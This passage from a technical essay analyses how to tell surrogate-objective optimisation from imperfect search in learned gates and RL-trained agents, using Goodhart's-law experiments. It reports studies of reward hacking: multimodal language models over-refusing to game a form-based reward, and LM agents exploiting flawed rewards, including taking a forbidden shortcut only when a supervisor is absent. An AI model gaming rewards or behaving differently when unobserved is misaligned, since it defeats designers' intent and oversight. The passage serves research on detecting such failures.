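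A more informative test is to measure the exact gradient of J where the gate has stopped, by running every expert on a large sample of inputs. In the earlier example with outputs of +1, −1 and 0.5, a gate trained on the blended loss settled at probabilities of about 0.27, 0.43 and 0.30. At that point, raising the third expert's score would still lower the average loss by about 0.16 per unit. The gate is therefore not at a local optimum of J, yet it stays there. By contrast, a gate that moves slowly along this gradient is still searching.

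Swapping the estimator usually changes the noise and the amount of exploration along with the bias. An unbiased estimator solved the small task of Kool and colleagues, but in the language models of Gong and colleagues the fully unbiased gate did worst, so a drop in J after the swap doesn't rule out that the old estimator was following a surrogate objective. Sometimes the swap makes no difference. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that Gumbel-based training collapsed in one of their image-classification designs just as ordinary policy-gradient methods did, and they blamed the architecture. To isolate the bias, an engineer can fix the weights, average many updates from each estimator and compare the directions of the averages.

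Forced exploration has to last long enough for a neglected expert to improve. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) describes one method, ε-greedy routing, in which the system sometimes picks an expert at random and then switches to the learned gate. If J is better afterwards, the cause may be the experts' extra training rather than the gate. If the gate reverts, the exploration may have been too short. Xu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their transformer experiments by suppressing an expert and then checking whether ordinary training on the task loss restored it.

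Adding experts can hurt for reasons other than a surrogate. A gate that relied on noisy estimates without correcting for the noise did worse than random choice once it had eight worthless alternatives, and more experts also leave less training data for each. The test therefore works best with frozen experts that are clearly useless. Suppose two experts with outputs of 3 and −3 are added to the three in the blended-loss example, and the gate starts from equal probabilities. Training on the blended loss leaves those probabilities almost unchanged, because the new outputs cancel. The blended loss still reaches 0, but the average loss of a single draw rises from 0.77 to about 4. Exact training on the average loss would push the new experts' probabilities toward zero.

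An engineer can also start training from an ideal gate and see whether the gate stays there, which is a stronger test than comparing scores. In the same three-expert example, the ideal gate always picks the third expert. If the gate starts near that ideal, at 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99, training on the blend moves it to about 0.02, 0.34 and 0.64, and the average loss doubles from 0.26 to 0.52. Exact training on the average loss would keep it near the ideal. If the experts are learning too, the engineer has to start from experts that suit the ideal gate, because otherwise the gate may move away simply because doing so lowers the average loss.

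### When J rises and then falls

The best-known sign of proxy optimisation is that the true objective first improves and then gets worse during training. Suppose a gate chooses among three experts, which the proxy values at 1, 0.9 and 0 and the true objective, J, values at 0.3, 1 and 0. The gate's probabilities are a softmax of the proxy values divided by a temperature, which the engineer gradually lowers. The probabilities start out equal, which gives an average J of 0.43. At first, the gate mostly stops choosing the third expert, which is bad on both measures, and J rises to 0.58. After that, the gate mainly shifts probability from the second expert to the first, because the proxy values the first more highly even though J is lower there. As the temperature approaches zero, the gate always picks the first expert and J falls to 0.3.

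Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They used grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two to obtain proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then found the best policy for each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure λ, which runs from 0 to 1. With the true reward scaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, their measure of the fall is

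$$\max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} J_0(\pi_\lambda) - J_0(\pi_1)$$

where $J_0$ is the true reward and $\pi_\lambda$ is the policy at pressure λ. This is the highest true reward along the way minus the final one. Over 30,400 data points, it was above zero in 19.3 per cent of cases.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible frequencies of actions form a solid with flat faces. If the directions that increase the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy raises both while the search stays inside the solid. When the search reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the invented example, the gate reaches such a face when it has almost stopped using the third expert.

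A fall in J is therefore good evidence of a proxy, but if J doesn't fall, that is only weak evidence against one. In four cases out of five, the true reward never fell, even though most of the proxies differed from it. The exact share depends on how the researchers sampled their environments and proxies. They also report that the effect is milder when agents discount the future heavily. It may therefore be even less common in gates that route each input once, though the three-expert example shows that it can occur there.

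Imperfect search can produce a similar curve if someone measures J on new data. *Modular Deep Learning* warns that modular networks may overfit to noise because they can model subsets of examples separately. J then keeps rising on the training data while it falls on new data. An engineer should therefore plot both alongside any suspected surrogate. If the surrogate rises while J falls on the same training inputs, overfitting isn't the explanation.

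### Learned gates against an ideal gate

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran the most systematic comparison with an ideal gate. They generated data from known rules. In the simplest version, each input was two random numbers and a label naming the rule, and each rule was a different weighted sum of the numbers. The systems had as many experts as rules, from 2 to 32, so a perfect gate would give each rule its own expert.

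They compared four kinds of system. One was a single network without experts. The other three blended the experts' outputs, with weights that depended on the whole input, on the rule's label alone, or on a fixed assignment of one expert to each rule. The fixed assignment served as the ideal gate. They drew five tasks for each setting and trained models from five random seeds on each task, about 20,000 models in all, using simple networks, attention layers and recurrent networks.

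The ideal gate won most of the comparisons, and it also learned faster. Its advantage was large with many rules and small with few. The learned gates left some experts underused and gave others several rules, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. One of the measures of collapse was

$$1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

where R is the number of rules and p(m) is expert m's average share of the weight. It is 0 if the least-used expert gets a fair share and 1 if that expert gets nothing. Random weights also scored well on it, since they use every expert, but they specialise badly. An even load is therefore no proof of a good gate here either.

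A short proof in the appendix makes the experiment useful for diagnosis. It shows that, given enough capacity, a gate that sees the whole input can represent any gate that sees only the label, including the ideal gate. The learned gates could therefore have matched the ideal one. They were trained on the task loss alone, with soft weights and ordinary backpropagation, so there was no balancing term and no mismatch between a blend and a single draw. In the regression experiments, the reported loss was also the training loss. When the ideal gate does better on that loss, and the learned gate could have represented it, the shortfall points to imperfect search. Mittal and colleagues similarly conclude that good solutions exist but end-to-end training doesn't find them.

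Another of their comparisons supports this. The gates that received only the label generally did better than the gates that received every input. Removing inputs can't raise the best attainable J, because a gate that receives them can always leave them unused, but it can make a good solution easier to find.

The experiment has several confounders. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune their training settings, and better-tuned gates might have closed some of the gap. Each gate also trained with its own experts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate's choices. The researchers trained the classification systems on a loss but evaluated them by error rate, which makes the argument slightly weaker for those systems. Because they tested only soft weights with unlimited fresh data, the experiment provides little evidence about top-k selection or overfitting.

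The more recent hand-made language gate of Falke and colleagues also beat every learned gate. But they trained their learned gates with balancing methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imperfect search from that of a second objective. Repeating the design of Mittal and colleagues using top-k selection, with and without a balancing term, would separate the two.

### Failures that training created

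A bad choice after training doesn't show that training caused it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures that training introduced from those the models already had. They studied language models that also process images, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A better reward also matched keywords against reference answers. A much larger model, not used in this training, judged the results.

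With the simplest reward, the smallest model's reward kept rising while the judge's ratings steadily fell, without rising first. By the end, its ratings were on average 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than before reinforcement learning, and the judge classed 42.6 per cent of its answers as reward hacking. That share was lower for the largest model, at 18.3 per cent, but the judge still rated 54.9 per cent of its answers worse than those of the model it started from.

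To trace the cause, the researchers compare two rates. One is the overall share of hacking answers. The other, the newly rewarded failure rate, is the share among answers for which training raised the reward:

$$P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

In several settings, the failure rate was higher among newly rewarded answers than overall, and Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure doesn't quite support this, because it doesn't exclude cases where the earlier answer had already failed. Suppose a model fails on the same 40 of 100 questions before and after training, but training adds highly rewarded phrases to 30 of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The failure rate is then 40 per cent overall and 60 per cent among the newly rewarded answers (30 of 50), even though training caused no new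 failures.

The change in ratings is better evidence, because it compares each answer with the earlier one and shows the effect of changing only the reward. With keyword matching, ratings rose on average at every model size, by 0.21 for the smallest model and 0.22 for the largest. This improvement came from changing the objective rather than the search, which fits the surrogate explanation. The repair was incomplete, since the judge still rated 26.4 per cent of the largest model's answers worse than before. In the smallest and largest models, the newly rewarded failure rate also exceeded the overall rate under keyword matching, even though average quality had improved. All the figures depend on the judge, which is also a model and may share some of the trained models' errors.

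Adding information to the reward didn't always reduce hacking. When the researchers added a check for visual evidence that only looked for keywords, hacking rose at every model size, for example from 11.9 to 14.1 per cent in the largest model. On questions about charts, where another model checked the evidence, hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. The tasks also differed, so the quality of the check may not explain the whole contrast.

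A similar before-and-after comparison would work for a gate that receives further training. The engineer can run the old and new gates on the same inputs with the same frozen experts, measure their choices on J, and count the inputs on which the old gate chose well and the new one chooses badly. If the suspected surrogate improved on those inputs, the count supports the surrogate explanation. The count alone could also reflect ordinary forgetting, since training on new data can spoil old choices without any second objective. The comparison is nearly useless for a gate trained from scratch because its initial choices are random.

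Yao and colleagues also warn that when a reward is easy to exploit, more exploration can help a system find better exploits. Forcing a gate to explore may therefore lower J if training optimises a surrogate, whereas with the right objective, exploration lowers J only while it lasts.

### A flawed reward and an early lock-in together

Both explanations can apply at once. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe a case where both seem to. They turned small grid worlds into text and used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move through them. The models are whole agents rather than gates, but in each world the researchers know both the observed reward, which training uses, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

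In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped on and off a single arrow tile instead. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that the agent should avoid, but crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The table gives results for the two larger models, and its figures after training are approximate.

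| World and model size | Hidden reward before | Hidden reward after | Observed reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −23.1 | 0 | 22 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −28.7 | 0 | 22 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion, two of three runs | −56.0 | 10 | 25 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | 25 | 40 |

Çağatan and Zhao emphasise the gap between the two rewards, which was small or absent before training. But the hidden reward also rose a lot, so checking whether J fell between start and finish would miss the problem here, as it did for the balancing loss.

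The Absent Supervisor results allow a rough division of the shortfall in hidden reward between a flawed reward and imperfect search. The best possible score is about 40 on either reward. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the observed reward, so better search could have added little there, and the 15 points it lacks on the hidden reward come from the flaw in the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model has the same 15-point gap between its rewards, but it also falls 15 points short of the best observed reward because of imperfect search. Çağatan and Zhao don't make this division, and the runs with the larger model ended before training had converged.

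Boat Race is more complicated. A much larger model, not trained on the game, completed laps and scored 24.1 on the observed reward and 48.4 on the hidden one. Completing laps therefore scores at least as high as oscillating, even on the flawed observed reward. But another large model, told to complete laps, did so less skilfully and scored only 6.8 and 22.0. Switching from those laps to oscillating would raise the observed reward by about 15 and lower the hidden reward by 22, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

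The flawed reward thus makes oscillating more attractive than imperfect laps, and a model that has settled into oscillating never tries good laps. The right reward would not have favoured oscillating, but a better search of the flawed reward might also have found the good laps. Their advantage of about 2 points, however, comes from comparing different models and is too small to rely on.

Lock-in can happen even when the reward is correct. In a third environment, Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent should reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point with every step. Most of the models learned to head for the water, because a short episode that ends there loses fewer points than a long one spent wandering. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but its other runs did not do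 so reliably. Heading for the water is a result of imperfect search on the right objective, but from behaviour alone it looks as if the agent's objective is to reach the water.

The researchers also tried to force exploration. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. The surrogate explanation predicts this, because the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent. A small bonus for randomness in the model's word choices changed nothing in any of the three worlds where training had gone wrong, and a bonus ten times as large made the output incoherent. The small bonus's failures aren't evidence of a surrogate, because it also failed in Island Navigation, where the reward was correct. It probably never produced the exploration that the test requires. Çağatan and Zhao likewise suggest that random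 variation in single words doesn't make a model commit to a different route.

A more direct test would first train the models on demonstrations of the intended behaviour, then continue training with the same reward. In Island Navigation, a model that already reaches the goal should keep doing so. In Absent Supervisor, a model that always takes the safe path should drift back to the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. In Boat Race, training would tend to preserve good laps but replace clumsy ones with the oscillation.
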